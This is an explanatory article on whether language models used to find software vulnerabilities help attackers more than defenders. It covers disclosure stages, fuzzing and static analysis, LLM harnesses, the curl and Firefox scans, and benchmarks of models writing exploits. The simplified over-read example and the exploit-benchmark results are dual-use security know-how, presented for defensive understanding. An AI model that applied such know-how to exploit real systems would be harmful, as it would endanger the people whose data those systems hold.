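# Finding Software Vulnerabilities with Language Models: Do Attackers Gain More than Defenders?

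## What is a software vulnerability, and how is one found and fixed?

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids, such as handing private records to a stranger. For decades, security researchers have looked for these errors to get them fixed, while criminals and intelligence services have looked for them to break in. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read a program's source code (the text its programmers wrote) and do much of this searching. Both sides can use these models, and which side gains more depends a good deal on what has to happen after someone finds a flaw.

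### One missing check

Suppose a clinic runs a server for booking appointments. To check that the connection still works, a patient's phone occasionally sends the server a short word and the number of characters in it, such as "hello" and 5, and the server sends the word back. But the programmer never made the server check that the number matches the word. If a stranger sends "hello" and 5,000, the server will send back the five letters followed by the next 4,995 characters in its memory, which may include another patient's password.

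The missing comparison is a defect, which is any error in a program. It is also a vulnerability, because a stranger can use it to read information the clinic wants to keep private. Many defects are not vulnerabilities. If the server put the wrong weekday on its reminder letters, nobody could use that error to break in. Even the missing comparison would do no harm if the number always came from the clinic's own code. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities uses a similar definition. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability must have a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or the system stops working.

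A person who suspects the flaw can test for it by sending "hello" and the number 50 to a private copy of the server. If fifty characters come back, the flaw is real. An input that shows a flaw is real is called a proof of concept. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. In this case, it would send such messages repeatedly and pick the passwords out of the replies.

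The step from proof of concept to exploit is short in the clinic's case, but it can be very long. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that simple flaws in web applications often take only a few lines of code to exploit, while memory flaws in programs written in languages such as C may require the attacker to rearrange the program's memory first. The attacker may also have to get past protections that operate only while the program runs and do not appear in the vulnerable code. So a proof of concept that only crashes a program does not show how close an attacker is to controlling it.

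The clinic is invented, but the flaw is a simplified version of a real one, Heartbleed, which was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses for encryption. One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the contributed code but missed the error, and OpenSSL released the flawed version in March 2012. For two years, anyone who knew of the flaw could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. The fix took a few lines of code, as David Wheeler notes in his post-mortem, *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014).

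### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability goes through about six stages before it stops being a danger. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988, and its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists nearly the same stages. That list puts confirmation after the report, when the software's developer checks the claim, but a careful finder also checks the claim before reporting it.

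| Stage | What happens | Who does it | What the flaw is called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone suspects a flaw (a candidate finding) | Researcher, developer or attacker | Zero-day |
| Confirmation | A reviewer reproduces it or otherwise judges it real (a confirmed finding) | Finder, then developer | Zero-day |
| Private report | The finder tells the developer, sometimes through a coordinator | Finder | Zero-day |
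| Fix | The developer writes and tests a repair | Developer | Zero-day until the fix is available |
| Release | The developer publishes the fixed version and a notice | Developer | N-day |
| Installation | Owners of affected machines update them | Everyone who runs the software | N-day on each machine not yet updated |

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet, often because the developer does not know about it. Attackers can use one for a long time. DC3 (2026), the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre, described a flaw in Cisco software for managing company networks that a state-backed group had been exploiting since 2023. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) cites a large study which found that zero-day attacks went undisclosed for 312 days on average.

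An N-day is a vulnerability that the developer has disclosed and fixed but that remains on machines that have not installed the update. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and its installation on those machines. In open-source software, the gap can begin before the official release, because the fix may appear first in the code, which anyone can read.

Heartbleed shows how much longer it can take to install a fix than to write one. A Google team found the flaw on March 21, 2014 and reported it to OpenSSL on April 1. OpenSSL published the fix six days later, on April 7. The next day someone used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency. On June 21 about 309,000 public web servers were still vulnerable. In July 2019 a search on Shodan, which indexes devices connected to the internet, still found about 91,000 vulnerable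 devices.

The private report is part of a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and both delay publication so that a fix can come out before attackers learn of the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain have published guidance on this for software suppliers. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) asks suppliers to publish a policy, answer researchers within a set time (two to three business days, for example) and agree on a publication date. An ideal report includes a minimal proof of concept and an assessment of the harm. The recipient then has to triage the reports, which means checking them, removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. In open source, this work falls to the maintainers,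 who are responsible for accepting changes to the software and are often unpaid volunteers.

Keeping a vulnerability secret gives developers limited time to fix it. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw on their own. A second discovery can come soon after the first. For example, Google found Heartbleed after it had gone unreported for two years, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later.

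Writing the fix is harder than it looks, even for a flaw as simple as the clinic's. Suppose a proof of concept uses the number 5,000, and the programmer responds by making the server refuse any number above 1,000. The proof of concept stops working, but a stranger who sends "hello" and 900 still gets 895 characters of other people's data. CSET calls this mistake patching the exploit, and says a sound fix has to deal with the root cause along every path that leads to it. In a large program, the developer must also avoid breaking or slowing anything else that depends on the same code.

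The release usually comes with a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue. Its identifier (Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160) lets a hospital, a software supplier and a government agency know that they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations of several kinds, many of them software suppliers, to assign identifiers. They must publish the record within 72 hours of making an identifier public. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a CVE record doesn't prove that a fix is available. Some suppliers include the fix in an ordinary update without announcing it. CISA advises against these silent fixes because users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it is for. However, attackers also read the announcements.

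### Three older ways of looking

Before language models, people found vulnerabilities mainly by reading code, by running programs that analyse code, and by feeding software strange inputs until it failed. All three methods missed Heartbleed for two years, though it was a well-known kind of error in heavily examined software.

People can find flaws by reading source code, as Google's team did with Heartbleed. A human reader can also know what the program is supposed to do, an advantage that is hard to automate. This matters because some flaws break no general rule of programming. For example, a shop's website may run exactly as its programmer wrote it and still let a customer apply the same refund twice. CSET lists flaws in complex business logic, like this one, among those that are hard to find with automated techniques.

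Reading is slow, though, and reviewers mostly see what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, a code change with two planted vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. Participants who were told that the review was about security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those given no special instruction. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the planted flaws. The result is encouraging because such an instruction is easy to give, but it also suggests that everyday review, where the reader mainly asks whether a new feature works, misses flaws that the same reader could have caught.

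Static analysis means examining code automatically without running it. An analyser might trace a number that arrives from the internet and warn if the program uses it as a length before checking it. The analysis takes little effort to repeat after every change and can cover many inputs at once. In principle it is well suited to the clinic's flaw. Yet Wheeler found that several leading commercial analysers would have missed Heartbleed in normal use, because OpenSSL's code passed data through so many layers that the tools' rules of thumb could not follow it. One maker's product could find the flaw after its staff switched on a slower analysis for the right part of the code, but Wheeler says this hardly counts if one already knows where to look. An anonymous user who tried a free research tool after the news broke reported that it did catch the flaw, but described it as "a bit difficult to run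 and interpret".

Newer analysers have not solved the problem. Tang and colleagues ran three widely used ones (CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep) in seven configurations on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half taken after a security fix. They counted the warnings in the files each fix changed, then scored each configuration by how often a vulnerable snapshot drew more warnings than a fixed one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. The seven configurations scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Later releases of CodeQL caught more of the vulnerable snapshots, but their false alarms on fixed ones rose at nearly the same rate.

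This is a severe test, because a fix may change only a few lines and an unrelated warning in the same file counts equally before and after the fix. The warnings may still be useful, but the presence or absence of one is weak evidence of whether a file contains a particular flaw. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the logs recorded parsing problems or timeouts even though every run reported success, so a successful run doesn't mean that the tool analysed all the code. A wider survey of 246 security analysers, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), found claims of detecting even one exploitable vulnerability for only 11.8% of them.

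Fuzzing, by contrast, means running the program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for a crash or another sign of trouble. A fuzzer doesn't need to be given the correct output for each input, so it can try far more inputs than a programmer could write tests for. When it finds a failure, it also has the input that caused it, which settles much of the argument over whether the problem is real. By its own count, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs by May 2025. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, examined 23,907 of the service's earlier finds and concluded that it often caught errors quickly and developers often fixed them quickly.

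A fuzzer can't try every possible input. Wheeler estimates that testing every input to a program that adds two 64-bit numbers would take one ordinary processor 13.5 sextillion years. Fuzzers also need a visible symptom, such as a crash, to detect a flaw. Heartbleed made a server read too much memory, which usually does not cause a crash, so ordinary fuzzing missed it. Codenomicon found the flaw using a fuzzer with a new extension. In 2015 another researcher combined a free fuzzer with a tool that forces a crash on any out-of-bounds read, and found Heartbleed in six hours.

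Fuzzing can leave most of a program untested even after years. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, by a security researcher at GitHub (which develops CodeQL), reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. The fuzzers had been reaching about 19% of its code. Better coverage would expose more bugs, but not all of them. In one example, the fuzzer ran a faulty function 1,910 times without trying the one value that made it fail. Other flaws appear only with an input of several gigabytes, or when the program runs for longer than the few milliseconds a fuzzer typically allows for each attempt.

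No combination of these methods finds every vulnerability, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that none will. Results going back to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem imply that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether any input leads to an exploitable state. CSET notes that this limit also applies to AI. The methods can still improve a great deal, however, because most newly discovered vulnerabilities are variants of familiar kinds, as Heartbleed was.

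### The same search on both sides

Frontier models are the most capable language models at a given time. People can usually use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them. Open-weight models have parameters (the numbers that training produces) that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier.

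An attacker and a defender can use the same model to search the same code and get the same list of suspected flaws. The attacker needs only one flaw they can exploit, while the defender has to find that flaw, fix it, and get the fix installed on the affected machines. If the search becomes easy for everyone, do attackers gain more than defenders?

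## How does a language model look for defects in code?

A language model can read a function, explain what it does and suggest how someone might misuse it. That may be nearly enough for a very small program. But large programs have thousands of functions, and a model's accuracy drops when the relevant part is in the middle of a long text. So developers run the model inside a harness, which is software that chooses what code the model sees, runs tools for it and checks its answers.

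A typical harness splits the code into small units and keeps the ones that outside input can reach. The model then lists possible defects in those units. The harness has the model challenge each one, tests those that hold up, and reports the ones that remain, with the evidence.

### From 64,132 functions to 144 findings

OpenAnt is a free tool that works this way. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes the tool's design and the results of running it on eight open-source projects. Korda and Evron work at Knostic, which sells security products for AI systems.

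| Stage | What it is for | Left in all eight projects | Left in OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the code into functions and map which ones call which | Gives the model pieces small enough to read | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Keep functions that outside input can reach | Drops code that a remote attacker can't touch | 2,281 | 390 |
| Sort these by how exposed they are | Drops code that looks harmless or only protects other code | 586 | 49 |
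| Propose candidates | Picks out functions that someone might misuse | 376 | 28 |
| Challenge each candidate | Drops flaws that no realistic attacker could use | 190 | 3 |
| Test the survivors | Shows whether the flaw works in practice | 144 | 1 |

The first two stages use ordinary program analysis and no language model. In the clinic's booking server, OpenAnt would keep the code that answers a phone's test message, because a stranger can send it anything, and remove code that only prints the staff rota. It then supplements each remaining function with the functions it calls, and the ones those call, so that the model can interpret it without loading the whole program.

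This filter removed 97% of OpenSSL's functions and 96.4% of functions overall. The full evaluation cost $1,461, and Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the filter. But the filter can also miss real flaws, because if OpenAnt fails to recognise a place where outside input enters, the model never examines the code that input reaches. The paper does not estimate how many flaws the filter missed this way.

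The model sorts the functions by exposure, which took nearly three quarters of the money because it has to follow calls back and forth through the codebase. It then examines each exposed function to see where the input comes from and whether anything prevents misuse.

In the challenge stage, the model has to argue from the position of a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator password or access to the server's files. It must try several approaches and record where each one fails. A flaw counts only if it would harm someone other than the attacker. About half of the candidates did not pass this stage, some because the program cleaned the input first or required a login.

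Finally, a model writes a small program that tries to exploit the flaw, and OpenAnt runs it in an isolated environment. These programs reproduced the flaw for 144 of the 190 remaining candidates. The other 46 aren't necessarily false alarms. The flaw did not appear in 13 of those tests, but most of the rest were inconclusive or broke down before producing a result. Flaws that depend on exact timing are especially hard to reproduce automatically.

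The count of 144 findings comes from the tool itself. Models from one family proposed the flaws, challenged them and wrote the tests, and Korda and Evron do not say how many of the findings the projects' maintainers accepted. Two workflow-automation tools, Flowise and n8n, account for 113 of the 144. OpenSSL cost the most to analyse, at $443, and yielded one reproduced finding.

### Flaws that do not crash anything

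OpenAnt looks for outside input that reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. Many other flaws are logic errors, like the shop website's double refund, and usually don't cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect. A model can notice some of them by comparing what the code does with what such code is supposed to do, which it learned from the protocol standards, manuals and many other programs in its training text.

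Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026). His *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) describes errors that analysers built on language models found in curl, all since fixed. One was in its support for TFTP, an old file-transfer protocol. A program using TFTP should communicate only with the address that first answers it, but curl accepted packets from any address. Someone else on the network could therefore insert their own content into a download. A fuzzer would treat this as a successful download.

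The analysers also compared the code with its comments. In one case, a comment said that the caller could leave out a certain value, but the program would crash if anyone did. (This can backfire, since an outdated comment can lead the model to report a flaw that isn't there.)

Another advantage is that the new analysers don't need a working build of the program. People can build curl in so many combinations, for so many operating systems, that nobody can run the older analysers on every build. Stenberg thinks this is one of the main reasons the new tools found so much, since they were reading code that hardly any other analyser had examined.

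The errors were mostly ordinary. One memory leak had been visible in the code for over a decade. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that he has not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of the usual kinds.

### Why a convincing report can be wrong

Suppose the clinic's programmers did check the length of each message, but in a different file, so that bad ones never reached the function that answers messages. A model given only that function might report a missing check. The report would be false, even if the model quoted the right lines and correctly explained why a missing check is dangerous.

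A model may also lack information about what the developers promised. In May 2026 Stenberg's team received a scan of curl made with Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours' work, the team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

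Asking a model to check its own reports helps, but not reliably. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), of the investment firm Georgian, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one production codebase and had each model review its own findings. The models rejected 1,232 reports, but a later review judged 680 of these to be true. Many of the 680 duplicated findings that the models had kept, but some were real flaws that the models discarded altogether. The models also kept some false reports. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security findings that survived self-review were wrong or could not be confirmed.

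A test result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is. If the clinic's check is in the other file, the server will reject a message containing "hello" and 50, and the harness can drop the report before anyone reads it. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, an essay from a security institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues that this is what makes automated searching useful to defenders. If a tool produces only text, human reviewers have to weed out its false positives.

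A successful test also saves the developer much of the work of reproducing a real flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde send nothing to maintainers without a working proof of concept. But a person still has to judge the result, because the program may have misbehaved only because the test left out a protection that real installations have, or the bug may be of no use to an attacker.

### How much of the work the harness does

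When people say a model found a vulnerability, they usually mean that a model and a harness found it, often with a person directing them. For example, someone with access to Mythos ran the scan of curl and sent Stenberg the report. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and a main session checked each candidate against the source code. The search also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar ones.

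How much the harness adds depends partly on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models both with a bare instruction to look for vulnerabilities and with detailed guidance plus a map of how the program's functions connect. Gemma-4-31B, a small model, found 13 confirmed vulnerabilities per run with the bare instruction and 25.5 with the guidance and map. GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four, found 80 either way, but the guidance and map reduced the share of its reports that were false from 10% to 5.3%. These are averages of two runs, and a model's count could change by a third from one run to the next.

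Even with the bare instruction, GPT-5.5 had some harness. A scanner chose which files it should examine, agent software let it investigate them, and the model reviewed its own findings afterwards. The experiment therefore shows only that a more elaborate harness did not help GPT-5.5 find more defects, not that it needed no harness. Repeating the search did help. Across the 24 combinations, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs.

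*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional vulnerability researcher, argues that strong models will make most specialised tooling unnecessary. Its main example is the work of Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, which sells the model he uses. Carlini has the model start from each source file in turn and then check every resulting report in a separate pass. The essay puts the success rate at almost 100%. Carlini's setup is still a harness, since it chooses the starting points, lets the model open files and filters the results, but it is far simpler than OpenAnt. One veteran the essayist consulted disagreed, expecting the best results to keep going to people who combine models with program-analysis tools.

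Both views may be right, but for different models. A weak model needs help navigating a large program, while a strong one can often do this by itself. A confident report from either can still be wrong, so reports from both should be tested.

### From 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a Google project called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024), a vulnerability research team that partnered in the project, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a code browser and a debugger, and was given a recent change to SQLite as a starting point.

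The model's description of the flaw was vague at first and became clear only after its test had crashed the program. The team then fuzzed for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw, but they thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. In 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep, guided by intelligence about attackers' plans, had identified another SQLite flaw just before the attackers could use it.

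From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some older accounts put the success rate at 77%.

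The scoring reflected how much of a developer's time each result would save. A working fix earned up to 6 points, and an input that triggered the flaw earned up to 2. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems in *SoK*. Several of these researchers were at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. Five systems ran fuzzers and also used models to write inputs meant to trigger flaws. They passed even the model's failed inputs to the fuzzers, in case a small change would make them work.

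Most of the gap in scores came from systems breaking down during the contest, so the final ranking is a less reliable measure of who was best at finding flaws. The planted flaws may also have been fairly easy. Stenberg looked at the ones in curl and thought they were "rather straight forward".

While these teams were building harnesses, many other people were asking chatbots for vulnerabilities and sending in whatever came back. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities. In August, Big Sleep sent curl the first accurate report that seemed to have used AI. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of over two hundred possible problems, produced mostly with an AI analyser called ZeroPath, which led to about 50 fixes.

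By spring 2026, bad reports to curl had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, although curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all the reports now involved AI. On February 1, curl had stopped paying for reports, which may have driven away some people who only wanted the money. But people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and he said in etn.se's *New problem* that the main reason was better tools.

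Most reports to curl still did not describe a vulnerability, though more of them than before identified a real bug. They also often included a working proof of concept, and writing one used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. According to Stenberg, both the models and the human reporters were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

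## How good are the strongest models at finding vulnerabilities?

By spring 2026 the strongest models could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in programs that experts had tested for years. The best-documented case is Firefox, because its developer, Mozilla, published how it ran the search and how it rated the results. Firefox is also a hard test. A browser runs code from any website its user visits, so Mozilla and outside researchers have long fuzzed and reviewed Firefox.

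### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities, then 271

In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces known vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted a harder test, so it gave the next model, Opus 4.6, old versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of their known flaws, but its training data might have described those flaws. The researchers then asked it to search the current version for unreported ones.

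After twenty minutes, Opus reported a memory flaw in the part of the browser that runs websites' JavaScript. Three researchers checked it before Anthropic filed a report, and by then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla told Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security. Over two weeks, Opus scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

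Mozilla counted 22 of these as vulnerabilities. It rated 14 high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). The 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025. The other 90 or so did not concern security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla had asked for unsorted crashes, so the low proportion of vulnerabilities is not evidence of poor performance.

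Mozilla then built its own harness, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The harness runs on top of Mozilla's fuzzing system, so the model can write a test case, run it and see whether the browser fails. In earlier trials, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale.

The engineers started by asking Opus 4.6 to find ways out of the sandbox, the walled-off process in which Firefox runs a website's code. They watched the sessions so they could adjust the instructions. Once this worked, they ran many copies in parallel, each on its own virtual machine with one file to search. They also had to connect the harness to the rest of Mozilla's process, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse a harness but would have to build this surrounding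 process themselves.

When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, the restricted model that later scanned curl, it could put the model straight into the existing system. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had identified. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Fuzzers had missed one for years, although a very small web page with an oversized table could trigger it. But the bugs weren't of a new kind. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen none "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". This fits Stenberg's experience with curl. The main advance was the number of ordinary flaws a team could find in a few weeks.

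The rise from 22 to 271 vulnerabilities doesn't measure how much better Mythos is than Opus, because the harness had also changed and people who knew the code were now directing the search. Opus 4.6 had already found an "impressive amount" in Mozilla's harness, and monthly fixes had reached 60 to 70 before April. Mozilla's account doesn't include a fair comparison, which would run both models in the same harness on the same code.

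Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271, under three CVE records. It has since started publishing a separate advisory for each bug, so its CVE count would rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

### What Mozilla means by "high severity"

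Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug could do as much harm but requires the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. A low bug, such as a crash that exposes nothing, is far from harming anybody. Mozilla reserves a fourth rating, critical, for bugs that are as serious as high ones and are already public or known to be used by attackers.

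Mozilla gives a bug a high rating when it makes the browser fail in a characteristic way, such as by reading or writing outside the memory it should use, whether or not anyone has built an exploit. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any such failure with enough effort. Trying to build an exploit for each bug would take time away from fixing bugs, and a failed attempt might wrongly suggest that a bug was harmless.

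An attacker usually needs more than one high-severity bug to take over Firefox. Exploiting a flaw in the JavaScript engine gives the attacker control of only a sandboxed process, and escaping the sandbox takes at least one more flaw. Several of the bugs Mozilla has published are sandbox escapes. For those, the model could assume that the attacker already controlled the sandboxed process.

Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. The logs showed many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route human researchers had used in earlier years. These attempts failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the browser to close off the whole route, instead of fixing each flaw separately.

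### Results from Anthropic's partners

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos so they could search their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Most partners found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

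This is weaker evidence than Mozilla's. The totals come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and most of the details remain private so that attackers can't use them before users have updated. The partners may also have judged severity by different standards. But they were examining code they knew well, and the count of ten thousand serious flaws would have to be very wrong for the true number to be small.

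### How outside firms checked the open-source findings

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had six outside security research firms check part of the results. The firms try to reproduce each candidate vulnerability, decide whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic checked a small number itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which also include findings by other Claude models.

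| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Which candidates the reviewed figure covers | Those that Mythos rated high or critical | All severities |

The 90.6% and 94.2% figures both show that the findings specialists examined from this process were usually real bugs, a great improvement on the reports curl was receiving in 2025. The rise from the first figure to the second doesn't show that the models became more accurate, because the two reviewed groups differ.

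However, "valid" bugs include those that someone else had already reported and those that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because outsiders can't normally reach the code or because the project never promised to resist that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these because it relies on the firms' verdicts and only learns later what the maintainers think. The firms can also make mistakes. A reviewer from outside a project could easily mistake a shortcoming that the project has already documented for a valid vulnerability. Three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos scan of curl were documented shortcomings of this kind.

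The reviewed findings, 17% of the candidates, are also not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those of high and critical severity. The other 31,590 probably contain a larger share of minor bugs. They might also contain more false positives, but nobody can tell from the published totals. If the 94.2% rate held for all the candidates, about 35,800 would be valid. If only half of the unreviewed ones were valid, the total would be about 21,800. Reviewing a few hundred candidates chosen at random would narrow this range considerably.

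Finding flaws is now much faster than dealing with them. By November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew.

### Why a high success rate doesn't show how much was missed

Suppose the clinic's booking server has 100 vulnerabilities. A model reports ten, and nine are real. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 90%. Its coverage, the share of the server's vulnerabilities that it found, is 9%. If the server had only those nine vulnerabilities, precision would still be 90%, but coverage would be 100%.

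The firms' reviews measure precision, but they can't measure coverage, because the reviewers only see what the model reported and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the software contains. A developer can raise precision while lowering coverage by having the harness discard every suspected vulnerability it can't reproduce.

Testers can measure coverage on software with known flaws, as DARPA did with the planted flaws in its contest. OpenAI has tested how well models find vulnerabilities in web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber, the security model that OpenAI released to a few approved customers in November 2026, found 40.3%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on, found 32.0%. Even the specialised model missed more than half of the flaws, though a team that gives the model its source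 code may do better.

Another way is to search the same software again by other means. In April, while Mythos was finding its 271 bugs, outsiders reported 41 more to Mozilla. Its staff found roughly 37 with other models and another 37 with techniques such as fuzzing. GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, although earlier AI models had checked it. Mozilla rated all 81 high severity, according to OpenAI's announcement, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

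Mythos may not have overlooked all 81 flaws. Mozilla had been directing its searches at selected parts of the browser, so some of the flaws may have been in files that Mythos never examined, and others in newer code. The distinction matters little to Firefox's users, since the flaws were there either way. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in April that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". He may be right, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't show that the code is safe.

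### Finding a flaw, rating it and exploiting it

News reports often treat a suspected bug, a confirmed vulnerability and a working attack as the same thing. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that this makes the reported totals hard to interpret, because these differ enormously in cost and value. (All three authors have ties to the companies Bynario or Vanta.) In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a buyer at that price expects an exclusive, working attack, which few bugs in a long list of findings would provide.

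Models are worse at judging severity than at finding flaws. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62.4%), judged 493 to be real but less serious, and rejected the rest. Mythos had therefore overrated 31% of the real flaws in this group. The review left out findings that Mythos had rated medium or low, so it is unclear how often it underrates flaws. GPT-6 Cyber showed that people had underestimated the severity of 30 known Firefox issues.

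Building exploits used to be much harder for models than finding flaws. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox, the model succeeded in only two cases. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, on a version of the browser without the sandbox and some other protections. In March 2026, Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the time being but were unlikely to keep it very long.

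Mythos, announced in April, did far better than other models on ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build an exploit. The benchmark automatically checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that every model could trigger the flaws, but that Mythos could run any code on 21 of the 41, while no other model in the same harness could do so on any. Cheng, Lucas and their colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models. The researchers who built ExploitBench then verified the results.

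A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and other open-source software. With two hours per task and some protections switched off, Mythos exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15.

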